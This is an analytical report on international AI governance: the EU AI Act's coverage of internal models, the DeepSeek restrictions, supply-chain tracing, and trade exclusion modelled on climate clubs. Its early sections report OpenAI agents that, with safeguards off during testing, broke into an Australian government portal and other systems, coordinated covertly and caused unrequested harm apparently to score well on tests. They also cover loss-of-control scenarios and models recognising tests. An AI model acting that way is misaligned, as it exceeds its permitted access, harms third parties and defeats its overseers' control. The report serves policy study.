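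OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, in a review of past training and test runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office did not hear until nine days after the email, so some of the delay was Australia's own. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports Albanese's complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to come forward.

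OpenAI has customers in Australia, but cutting them off would not have protected the portal, because the agent was working for OpenAI itself and came in through a public website. In the shielded-share model, all of the harm from this breach belongs in s.

#### Why border controls do not catch these accidents

The nearest AI equivalent of closing a country's airspace would be to block internet traffic from the developer, or from the whole country where it operates. Either would be much blunter than an import ban. Researchers abroad and a country's own citizens who are travelling also use public statistics portals. Blocking the developer's own addresses would also miss some traffic, since the agents in the Hugging Face case worked partly through other people's accounts and public services.

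Detection is also harder than with an airliner. The Australian government did not learn that an agent had been inside its portal until the developer told it 83 days later.

OpenAI is not the only company to have had such accidents. In a later issue of their newsletter, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, Hiscott and colleagues say that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. California's Attorney General says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is one side's account in a lawsuit, and the number does not show how serious most of the lapses were.

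Even 80 lapses could mean a very low failure rate. Information Age reported that OpenAI's review of past runs covered "billions" of them. If the total was 2 billion, 80 lapses would be one in 25 million runs. This is only an illustration, because the two counts may not cover the same runs and the review may have missed some lapses. But it suggests how a developer could make each run extremely reliable and still have dozens of accidents. Banning its products in other countries would not directly reduce the number of runs, though lost revenue might.

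Certification would face a trade-off here. OpenAI switched off the safeguards to measure the most that its models could do and decide what protection they would need on release. An international standard might well require similar tests. If it did, a national regulator's supervision of the tests would matter to other countries as much as the products it approved.

### Evidence on AI-assisted pathogens

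A contagious disease can cross a border regardless of the rules on trade in AI. If someone designed a pathogen with a model's help and released it in one country, another country's ban on the model would not slow the epidemic. The ban might hinder an attacker living in the country that imposed it, unless they could get similar help from a downloaded model.

The evidence for this danger comes from tests of what models can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models as a precaution, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies did not claim to have shown that the models could do this.

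A better test compares people who have access to a model with people who have only the internet. Several such studies found little or no benefit from AI. A more recent one found that models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help. Most of the earlier studies had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers, and the models they tested soon became outdated. The law also limits what researchers can try, so they often have to substitute harmless tasks for dangerous ones.

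Experts disagree mainly about what holds attackers back. If it is a lack of knowledge, a model that explains and troubleshoots could greatly increase the number of people able to cause an epidemic. Sceptics answer that a novice would still need equipment, controlled materials and the skill to carry out difficult procedures. In that case, AI might mostly help people who already have expertise, who are far fewer but individually more dangerous.

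Besides general-purpose chatbots, the specialised AI tools that scientists use to design proteins and other biological material also pose risks. One study that the report cites judged that 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools was both risky and free to copy. Another study, of 375 biological AI tools, found that only 3 per cent had any safeguards. If a country refused to import such tools, its neighbours could still download them, and an epidemic that began there could spread across the border.

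### Evidence on lasting loss of control

OpenAI lost control of its agents in July 2026 and regained it by stopping the tests, restricting access to the research model and repairing its systems. These steps would not work in a lasting loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think that such an event could lead to human extinction. Others consider it implausible because they expect that AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

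The report says that a loss of control would require a system with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. On the evidence to the end of 2025, the report concluded that existing systems were not capable enough, although they were improving in relevant ways. For example, it had become more common for models to recognise when they were being tested, which makes dangerous abilities harder to find before release.

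The 2026 incidents came too late to be included in that assessment, but they are relevant to all three conditions. The agents got past technical barriers and coordinated for days, which earlier systems had not done on this scale. They did harmful things that nobody had asked for, apparently to score well on a test rather than to gain lasting power. They had the opportunity because OpenAI had turned off safeguards and its staff had misjudged the early warnings. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" and predicted that other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable.

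None of this gives a probability. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, said at its launch in February that some concerns had been purely theoretical until the previous year, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, warns above all that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. These people know the technology well, but they are making forecasts, and other experts disagree.

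If the pessimists are right, an import ban might give a country a little protection, because a system that escaped its developer could do more damage where it already had access to power grids, banks and government networks. But OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal without ever having been given special access.

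## Laws triggered by sale and AI models that are never sold

Several governments already set conditions for selling AI. The most developed of these laws is the European Union's AI Act, under which regulators assess individual models and systems instead of certifying countries. Rules elsewhere are weaker. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other places that have no frontier developer of their own. Outside the EU, it found no binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated. Only 22 per cent of all the provisions it counted were in binding law, and most duties fell on the businesses that buy or use AI.

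### What brings a model under the AI Act

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A model becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Different events bring each under the Act.

For a general-purpose model, the triggering event is "placing on the market", which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archived copy of the enacted text, defines as making the model available on the EU market for the first time. This covers any supply, paid or free, for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the European Commission's guidelines count online access, cloud services and uploads to a public download site as placing on the market. The developer's location doesn't matter, so a Californian company that opens its service to customers in Spain takes on the same duties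 as a French one.

Another trigger is "putting into service", which means supplying an AI system for first use in the EU, either to someone else or for the supplier's own use. The Act also covers a company abroad if people in the EU use what its system produces. For example, if a German employer sent job applications to an American firm that ranks them with AI, the firm would come under the Act even though its system never left the United States.

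The scope of the output rule is unclear. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) points out that the Act's preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article refers to output that "is used" there. Neither wording fits an attack by an AI agent well. When OpenAI's agents took over the German wiki, their output reached the EU, but the wiki's moderators did not use it in any ordinary sense, and OpenAI had not intended it for them.

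With most imported goods, a government can hold the importer responsible. The law firm Freshfields notes that the AI Act recognizes importers and distributors of AI systems but not of general-purpose models. The Commission must therefore deal with the foreign developer, which has to appoint a representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. Developers of some open-source models do not need a representative.

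The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this approach, and the amended *Article 2* has the same wording on providers, users and output. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies to developers only when they place such a system on the market or put it into service. According to the preamble, it should not stop them from developing the technical capability.

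### The Commission's power to withdraw a model

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, ten times the sample licensing limit that Trager and colleagues suggested. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. According to its *General FAQ*, the developer must evaluate such a model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will.

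Under *Article 93*, according to the European Commission's official copy of the provision as it stood in July 2026, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with certain duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case.

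Duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

According to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), the Commission's model evaluation unit had only 36 people just before the powers took effect. On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

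The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic then raised the question of whether the Act covered them. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. By mid-October the AI Office was investigating both companies. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first test of the rules. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026).

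Withdrawing a model from the market, like grounding an aircraft, can protect customers in the EU whatever the developer's home regulator does. But the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was not on sale, so it could not be withdrawn from the market.

### The dispute over internal use

The EU AI Act does not state whether it covers models that a developer uses only internally. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research sets out the arguments on both sides and concludes that the Act covers many of these models.

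The argument for coverage begins with the phrase "for own use in the Union" in the Act's definition of "putting into service". A foreign developer that gives its Dublin staff an internal coding agent has arguably supplied a system for its own use in the EU. Those staff may also count as "deployers", the Act's term for people and organisations that use AI systems professionally. If the agent runs abroad and only its research results go to Dublin, the output rule might apply. Pistillo also suggests that "placing on the market" could include a company's use of a model in its own business, though he admits this stretches the words' ordinary meaning.

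The main argument against coverage is that the article on scope refers to putting systems into service, but for models it refers only to placing them on the market. On this reading, a developer can use a model internally without taking on any of the duties that apply to models. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

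Both sides can find support in the Act's preamble. *Recital 97*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts a model that a developer uses only for internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission, in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), took this to mean that the exemption does not cover such models.

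The preamble adds that a model counts as being on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Pistillo relies heavily on this, because a model needs software and permissions around it to do useful work inside a company. A preamble can help interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. The Commission's guidelines are not binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

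Two research exclusions also limit what the law covers. One exempts AI that a developer has built and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly and compares it with EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than research aimed at products. By that standard, a model that helps to build a company's next commercial model would not qualify. The other exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, so it might not apply when agents leave a test environment and enter other people's computers.

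Pistillo's reading fits the Act's purpose, since the models that developers keep to themselves are often their most capable. It would be odd to regulate a weaker model because a company sold it and ignore a stronger one that the company used every day. But all four of his arguments require some connection with the EU, such as an office, a user or a result used there. A developer without any such connection would probably remain outside the Act even if the court accepted all of them.

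### Following one model through the rules

Suppose a developer outside the EU trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the systemic-risk threshold. The developer never offers the model in the EU. Its staff use the model for six months to write code and run experiments, then replace it. Six months is realistic because OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for that long before releasing it.

The table shows how the Act would probably treat this model, and how some changes to the story would affect the answer.

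| Event | Does the Act apply to the model? |
|---|---|
| Training passes 10^25 operations | Probably not, if the developer has no plans to supply it in the EU |
| The developer tests it before putting it to work | Probably not, unless it tests in real-world conditions |
| Staff outside the EU use it for six months | Probably not |
| Staff in an EU office use the model or its results | Disputed |
| It does essential work on a product for EU customers | Arguably |
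| One of its agents breaks into a computer in the EU | Disputed |
| The developer sells it or publishes its weights in the EU | Yes |

In the original story, the developer probably never has any duties under the Act. The Act defines the "provider" of a model as someone who develops it and places it on the market, and this developer never places its model on the market. That would change if it planned to sell the model in the EU later. Developers of models with systemic risk must manage the risks throughout the model's life, including the period before release, so a planned sale can bring earlier internal work under supervision. A developer could avoid the duties by cancelling the European launch and still continue the same internal use.

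The case of the agent that breaks into a computer is the least certain. The Commission's guidelines count a model as on the market when a company uses it in an internal process that affects people's rights in the EU. A theft of Europeans' medical records would affect their rights, so the Commission could argue that the model was covered. The developer would reply that it had never intended the process to involve anyone in Europe. Even if the Commission won, it could have made this argument only after the theft.

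A ban would be even harder to apply than a duty. The Commission might be able to cut off an EU office whose staff were using the model, but colleagues abroad could keep using it. It could also fine a developer that had broken its duties, which might change the company's behaviour but would not stop the model directly.

A law in the developer's home country can apply without a sale or a foreign office. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models. Under the licences that Trager and colleagues propose, developers would have to give their home regulator information before creating a frontier model. Other countries could learn from a certificate whether such a law exists and works, but the certificate would not create one in a country that had decided not to join.

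### What governments banned when they banned DeepSeek

The restrictions on DeepSeek show what happens when a foreign developer both runs a service and publishes its weights. The Chinese company released its R1 model in January 2025. It had developed the model under severe limits on hardware exports to China (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). People could use R1 through DeepSeek's app and website, or download the weights and run the model themselves.

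Governments soon restricted the service, largely because they worried about how DeepSeek handled users' data. At the end of January, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In February, Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices but left the public free to use them. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app from that month until April, but people who already had it could keep using it. In June, Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content so that they would consider removing it from their German stores.

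None of these four measures stopped the public from downloading the weights, which remained on Hugging Face under a licence that let anyone use and alter them. The governments had restricted one company's service, but Microsoft and Amazon had begun offering R1 from their own data centres within days of its release.

Blocking the DeepSeek app but not the R1 weights was reasonable if the main danger was that the company would collect personal data. Someone who runs R1 on their own computer sends nothing to DeepSeek, so blocking the app could remove most of that danger. It would do little about a model that could help someone plan an attack. Gomes also argues that limits on access can push people towards copies that nobody monitors, since free programs now run smaller models on ordinary computers. He offers more evidence that such copies are easy to get than that bans have caused people to switch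 to them.

The AI Act does apply to published weights, because uploading them to a public site counts as placing a model on the market. But R1 probably falls below the threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek reported that the underlying model uses 37 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) at a time, and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

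6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a third of the threshold. The Commission could still designate R1 as a systemic risk, but DeepSeek has until August 2027 to comply with the Act because it released R1 before August 2025.

People who alter an open model are even less likely to have duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally become responsible as providers only if their changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Gomes cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which a few dozen training examples removed a model's safeguards within minutes. Someone could make a model much more dangerous this way while staying far below the limit.

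### Tracing AI through a supply chain

The strictest import rule proposed by Trager and colleagues would bar a product if AI from an uncertified country had played any part in its supply chain. This rule could reach some internal use that the AI Act probably misses. Suppose the developer in the earlier example also makes video games and uses its internal model to write one. Regulators could bar the game under the import rule, while the AI Act would give them at most a disputed claim over the model.

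But the developer could stop using the model in its games division and export games again, while its researchers continued to use the model for riskier work. The rule affects training and internal use only through the goods a company exports, and those goods may have little to do with the danger.

Enforcing the rule would also require a way to find out which AI a manufacturer had used. Trager and colleagues expect that export controls would have to evolve to deal with software, but they do not describe a test that would reveal whether an uncertified model had helped design a product.

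Inspecting the product would rarely help. Some developers add watermarks, hidden patterns that can help identify text or images as the work of a particular model, but a developer in an uncertified country would have little reason to add them. A watermark in a design document also would not show up in the finished brake or engine.

Governments could instead require every supplier to declare which AI it had used, but many companies could not answer accurately. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, which Gomes cites, 69 per cent said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. An honest supplier could therefore sign a false declaration because its managers did not know which AI tools their engineers had used.

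Small error rates add up in a long supply chain. If a product has 50 suppliers and each supplier's declaration independently has a 98 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all 50 are correct is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. These figures are invented, but a large manufacturer can easily have more than 50 suppliers.

Records of computing power would help more with models trained in certified countries, because uncertified countries might not keep them. Trager and colleagues want licensed data centres to report when customers train frontier models, and they suggest a registry of specialised chips. A certified country could use these records to confirm where a company had trained a model. A manufacturer could also save logs to show that it had used a certified model, but these would not prove that none of its engineers had used another.

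The origin of a model can be ambiguous. Alongside R1, DeepSeek published six smaller models. It made them by taking models from Meta, an American company, and Alibaba, a Chinese one, and training them further on R1's answers. If the United States had a certificate and China did not, regulators would have to decide how to classify a Meta model that DeepSeek had altered. They would often face similar decisions, since Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of them adapted from others.

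Tracing would work best with large exporters that already keep detailed records and submit to audits. Such a company might comply because it could lose access to a valuable market if a former employee revealed a false declaration. A small supplier several steps down the chain would be less likely to be caught, and a developer that used its model only for research and exported nothing would not have to declare anything.

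## Exclusion as pressure on the excluded country

The best defence of market exclusion is that a country that stands to lose foreign customers will regulate its developers, making everyone safer, including people who never bought the product. An Australian ban on OpenAI's services would not have kept its agent out of the Medicare portal, but an American regulator that made OpenAI control its internal agents might have. If Australia and other customers could bring about that regulation by threatening to buy elsewhere, exclusion would protect the portal.

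Threatening exclusion might do little economic harm. Barrett (1999) notes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a trade sanction that works never has to be used, because no country stays outside the agreement to suffer it.

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The excluded country values the market it would lose.
2. The other countries will carry out the threat.
3. The loss outweighs what the country gains by not complying, including military and strategic gains.
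4. The regulation that earns a certificate really lowers the risk.

### When a country would comply

A country complies if its expected market loss plus its own safety gain exceeds the cost of compliance:

p × L + G > C

L is what the country would lose in a year if the members of the certification regime excluded it, and p is the chance that they would. G is the safety benefit the country itself gets from regulation. C is everything it gives up by complying, including money spent on inspectors, faster product launches and any military advantage.

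The table applies the condition to two imaginary countries. All the figures are invented, in billions of dollars a year.

| | Small exporter | Power with a large home market |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if excluded (L) | 6 | 40 |
| Chance that members exclude it (p) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Expected market loss (p × L) | 4.8 | 12 |
| Own safety gain (G) | 0.5 | 10 |
| Cost of regulating | 1.5 | 15 |
| Military and strategic gains given up | 0.5 | 60 |
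| Total cost of compliance (C) | 2 | 75 |
| Does it comply? | Yes (5.3 > 2) | No (22 < 75) |

The threat of exclusion would lead the small exporter to regulate, which it would not do for its own safety alone. The large power would not regulate even if exclusion were certain, since 40 + 10 is less than 75. At a 30 per cent chance of exclusion, it would regulate only if exclusion would cost it more than 217 billion dollars a year.

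The power resists mostly because of the strategic gains. Without them, it would lose 15 by complying and would regulate. It would also regulate if it valued its own safety at more than 63 instead of 10. Good evidence that its developers endanger its own citizens could influence such a country more than any trade measure.

Other countries can also lower the cost of compliance. The help with inspections and regulators that Trager and colleagues propose could make a real difference to the small exporter, but would hardly change the large power's calculation.

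### Nordhaus's climate clubs

The most detailed theory of this kind of pressure comes from climate economics, where countries face a similar temptation. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to others. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) uses a simple model to show that a government considering only its own interest will charge its polluters a price per ton of carbon dioxide that covers only the damage to its own country. In a world of ten equal countries, each would charge a tenth of the efficient price, which covers the damage to all countries. With countries of their actual sizes, the average would be about 12 per cent of the efficient price.

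Voluntary agreements improve little on this. In the simplest version of the model, only groups of two or three countries are stable. As a group grows, each member has to do more and gains more by leaving while still benefiting from the others' efforts.

Nordhaus proposes a club whose members all adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff does not vary with the carbon emitted in making each product, because its purpose is to make outsiders join. He tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model with 15 regions. He assumed that each region pursues its own economic interest, that members do not pay one another to join, and that countries have amended trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation.

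Without a tariff, no region joined the club. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to capture all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a tariff of 5 per cent captured nearly all of them. At $100, the club achieved little except at the highest tariffs tested, which went up to 10 per cent.

He also works through the choice facing the United States, assuming that the other rich countries have joined, the carbon price is $25 and the tariff is 4 per cent. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

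| | Climate costs and benefits | Effect of the tariffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join | −1.2 | +36.7 | +35.5 |
| Stay out | +7.0 | −15.6 | −8.6 |
| Advantage of joining | −8.2 | +52.3 | +44.1 |

On climate grounds alone, the United States does better by staying out and letting other countries cut emissions. The tariffs make joining the better choice by adding $52.3 billion to the case for it. Most of that, $36.7 billion, is what the United States would gain by charging tariffs to the countries still outside. The other $15.6 billion is the penalty it would avoid by joining.

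This matters for AI because an import ban brings in no tariff revenue. If the United States gained nothing from penalising outsiders, it would gain only $7.4 billion by joining the climate club. If penalising outsiders cost it more than that, as a ban on useful products might, it would stay out.

### How much the lost market matters

Pressure on an outsider depends on who is in the club. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change*, retested Nordhaus's idea in a more detailed trade model, in which outsiders can retaliate with their own tariffs. A few core members start the club, and the other countries then decide whether to join. The researchers looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join. With the EU and the United States as the core, that price was $53 a ton and cut world emissions by 18.6 per cent. Adding China to the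 core raised the price to $89 and the emissions cut to 28 per cent.

They compared the club with taxes on the carbon content of imports, which did far worse. These border taxes, added to the carbon taxes countries would choose for themselves, achieved only 3.4 per cent of what a globally efficient carbon price could. Border taxes do not reach goods that never cross a border. They also give a foreign company no reason to cut its emissions, because they depend on its industry's average carbon content, which one company can hardly change.

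Certifying countries has the same drawback for a careful AI developer, which can't win back foreign customers by improving its own safety. It can, however, lobby its government, which is the target of both certification and a climate club. A developer with large foreign sales would have a strong reason to ask for regulation that it might otherwise oppose.

Exclusion puts less pressure on a country whose AI developers rely on domestic sales, state funding or investors. A laboratory that uses its best model only for its own research has no foreign sales of that model to lose. Excluding its country would hurt other exporters. For the pressure to reach the laboratory, those exporters would have to persuade their government to restrain a laboratory whose work they may know nothing about.

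The size of the loss also depends on what the ban covers. Nordhaus's tariff falls on all imports, while the AI proposal covers only products with uncertified AI somewhere in their supply chains. Such products were a small share of trade in 2023. If engineers everywhere come to use AI, the rule could cover most manufactured goods, which would make exclusion a very heavy penalty but also much more expensive to impose.

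### Whether the other countries would carry out the threat

Barrett argues that trade sanctions are often not credible because they also hurt the countries that impose them. Governments can easily threaten a huge penalty, but the larger the penalty, the less credible the threat. Cooperation is therefore often hardest where it would bring the most benefit, because a country with a lot to gain from breaking the rules will respond only to a severe punishment.

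Nordhaus avoids this problem by choosing a penalty that benefits the country imposing it. A large importing country that imposes a tariff can push down the price foreign sellers receive, and its treasury keeps the revenue. Banning foreign AI does neither. Hospitals and companies lose tools they were using, and any domestic suppliers can charge more.

A ban can still be in the excluder's interest if it protects the excluder's own industry. Barrett uses this to explain why the trade threat in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was believable. Members feared that the production they cut would move to countries outside the treaty, so they had their own reason to restrict trade with those countries. A country whose AI developers must follow costly safety rules would have a similar reason to keep out less regulated competitors. Most countries have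 no such developers and buy their AI from abroad, so carrying out the threat would only deprive them of good products.

Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled a climate agreement whose members threaten to stop trading with countries that stay out. The threat could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending on how much the countries differed. In some cases the threat would have held the agreement together if countries had believed it. Payments among the members could sometimes make the threat credible, which suggests that an AI regime might need to compensate the members that depend most on the excluded country's models.

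#### Retaliation and the tipping point

An excluded country can retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) argue in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that a promise not to retaliate, which Nordhaus assumes, is not credible. They build on a model that Barrett published in 1997 to explain the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

In their version, N identical countries trade with one another, and each decides whether to contribute to something that benefits all of them, such as a stable climate. Contributing costs a country more than it gets back from its own contribution. Those that contribute put tariffs on those that don't, which respond with tariffs of their own. Let f be what a country saves by not contributing, and w the value of free trade with one partner compared with a trade war. A country then does better by contributing only if the number of others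 that contribute is more than:

(N − 1) ÷ 2 + f ÷ 2w

Suppose there are 20 countries, and f is six times w. The formula gives 9.5 + 3 = 12.5, so at least 13 of the other 19 must contribute before contributing pays for a country. Below this tipping point, members do better by leaving. If f is more than 19 times w, linking the two issues can't help, because a country does better by staying out even when all the others have joined.

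The tipping point is always above half of the other countries, so a government that does not know what the rest will do is safer staying out. Every government might prefer that all contribute, and they could still fail to reach that outcome.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with students at two German universities, who played for money in groups of five. When trade was valuable, a player earned more by contributing if three of the other four also contributed. When trade was less valuable, all four had to contribute. In one version, a single player could force the group to link trade to contributions. All 20 groups with less valuable trade adopted the link, but fewer than half cooperated. In another version, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it, and those who had voted for it then had to contribute. Three-quarters of the groups with less valuable trade adopted the link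 this way, and all of those cooperated.

The players were students with a table of payoffs, not governments, and nothing in the game resembled a military rivalry. But the result supports starting a certification treaty's trade bans only after enough large markets have signed, because a country would then risk little by signing early.

### Making enforcement a condition of certification

Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement a condition of certification because countries might otherwise not carry out the threat of exclusion. Harack (2024), a co-author of the proposal, calls this "strong" enforcement in the presentation *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*. Under "basic" enforcement, each country chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries.

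Suppose the regime has one large member and five small ones (all numbers here are invented). Access to the large member's market is worth 12 a year to each small member, and access to each of the other four small markets is worth 1, for a total of 16. Each small member could also earn 6 a year by trading with an excluded country.

Under basic enforcement, a small member that trades with the excluded country gains 6 and loses nothing. Every small member has the same incentive, so the ban soon has little force. Under strong enforcement, a small member that trades with the excluded country loses its certificate and the 16 that comes with it. It therefore keeps the ban to protect its own exports, whether or not it cares about punishing anyone. Trager and colleagues say this reverses the usual free-rider logic "to some extent".

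The same example shows how a key country's departure could set off the cascade that they warn about. If the large member leaves and loses its certificate, a small member that stays in the regime keeps only the 4 it earns from the other small members. If it also left, it could regain 12 from the large country and 6 from the country that was already excluded, so the rule that kept small members in the regime now gives them a reason to leave.

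The remaining members could prevent this by going back to basic enforcement, but everyone can foresee that. A large member thinking of leaving may expect the others to relax the rule rather than lose its market, in which case the rule does little to keep it from leaving.

Strong enforcement also leaves the international body with a difficult decision. If the EU kept buying from an uncertified China, the body would have to withdraw the EU's certificate, and all the other members would have to bar European products. The body's board would probably look hard for a reason not to withdraw it. The threat is most believable against members the others could do without.

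### What a leading AI power would give up

The most capable AI developers are in the United States and China. In 2022, the two countries already attracted about 70 per cent of private AI investment in the 15 countries that received the most, according to figures reproduced by Trager and colleagues. Their regulation matters most to everyone else, and they are also the markets that other countries would lose the most by shutting out.

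The rest of the world would lose many of the best models, and the services built on them, if it excluded the United States. A threat to exclude China from a club led by the United States would be more believable, because American developers would welcome the ban. But China has a large home market, and it might see the club's standards as an attempt to hold back a rival. If both powers joined, the club could put enormous pressure on everyone else, but most of the countries under pressure would have no frontier developer to regulate.

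That last arrangement would still have some use. Trager and colleagues expect the ability to build dangerous systems to spread to many more countries. A small country considering weak rules to attract developers would then be in much the same position as the small exporter in the table, and exclusion could deter it before the developers arrived.

Climate clubs have similar trouble with the countries that would have to change the most. Canada joined in 88 per cent of Nordhaus's scenarios with a tariff, but South Africa, which has a carbon-intensive economy, joined in only 45 per cent. A higher carbon price makes this worse because the cost of meeting the standard climbs steeply with the price, while the trade penalty for staying out remains the same. This is why the $100 club failed. A country whose economy and armed forces depend on leading in AI would face the same calculation under a strict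 safety standard.

These models also include nothing like an arms race. Nordhaus assumes that countries maximise their economic welfare, and paying to cut emissions does not make a country easier to attack. A government that slows its AI developers may fear that doing so will make it easier to attack. That fear depends on what its rival does, so the cost of compliance does too. Suppose the large power in the table would give up 60 in strategic gains if it regulated alone, but only 5 if its rival regulated too. If both regulated, compliance would cost the large power 20 in total, and avoiding an expected market loss of 12 while gaining 10 in safety would be just enough to justify it.

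So exclusion might reinforce an agreement between the two powers even if it could not force one on them. The two powers share some interests. Trager and colleagues mention preventing global catastrophes and keeping smaller actors from threatening them, for example with open models. But if these interests lead them to agree, their main reason is their own safety, and the threat to their exports adds a little.

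If the regime covered only civilian AI, signing would also put governments at less of a strategic disadvantage, because they could keep their military projects out of it. But certification would then cover less of the danger, since a model built under direct military authority could also escape its operators.

Some proposals exclude rivals from the start. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips and restrict adversaries' access. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that such a coalition could not see what was happening in the places where much of the risk lies, and that countries with no part in writing the rules would have little reason to respect them. He contrasts the coalition with nuclear inspections, which governments designed for rivals as well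 as friends. He concedes that inspection is difficult even with broad membership, noting that in 2001 the United States abandoned talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons after a decade of work.

His objection is strongest against permanent exclusion on political grounds. Exclusion puts pressure on a government only if that government can regain access. If it expects its rivals to refuse it a certificate whatever it does, it has nothing to gain by meeting the standard.

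### Whether a certificate would mean less risk

A country that gives in and regulates benefits other countries only if its regulation works. In the shielded-share model, pressure is supposed to lower r, the chance of a failure in the exporting country. A law that satisfied the auditors but did not lower r would restore trade without protecting anyone.

The need to attract members pushes standards down. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, a ton of carbon dioxide does $156 of damage, but the highest carbon price that every country would accept is $89 with the EU, the United States and China as the core, and $53 without China. In the published version of the paper, the club achieves between 33 and 68 per cent of the best possible cut in emissions, depending on the core. Bourany (2024) also concludes that a climate club can take in more countries only by lowering its carbon tax.

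Barrett argues that an agreement can include every country and still suffer from free riding if its members have agreed to do too little. He thinks a broad, shallow treaty is better for some problems. Climate change may be one of them, since a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from and every cut helps.

Partial measures may work less well for AI than for climate change. A modest standard in every country could prevent many routine accidents, but it might do nothing about a lasting loss of control if a single sufficiently capable system could cause one and the standard did not prevent it. Nordhaus acknowledges that he did not model a level of emissions beyond which damage becomes unlimited, and that such a threshold would raise different questions for the design of a club. His percentages are therefore no guide to how much safety a nearly complete AI regime would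 provide, especially with a holdout among the leading developers.

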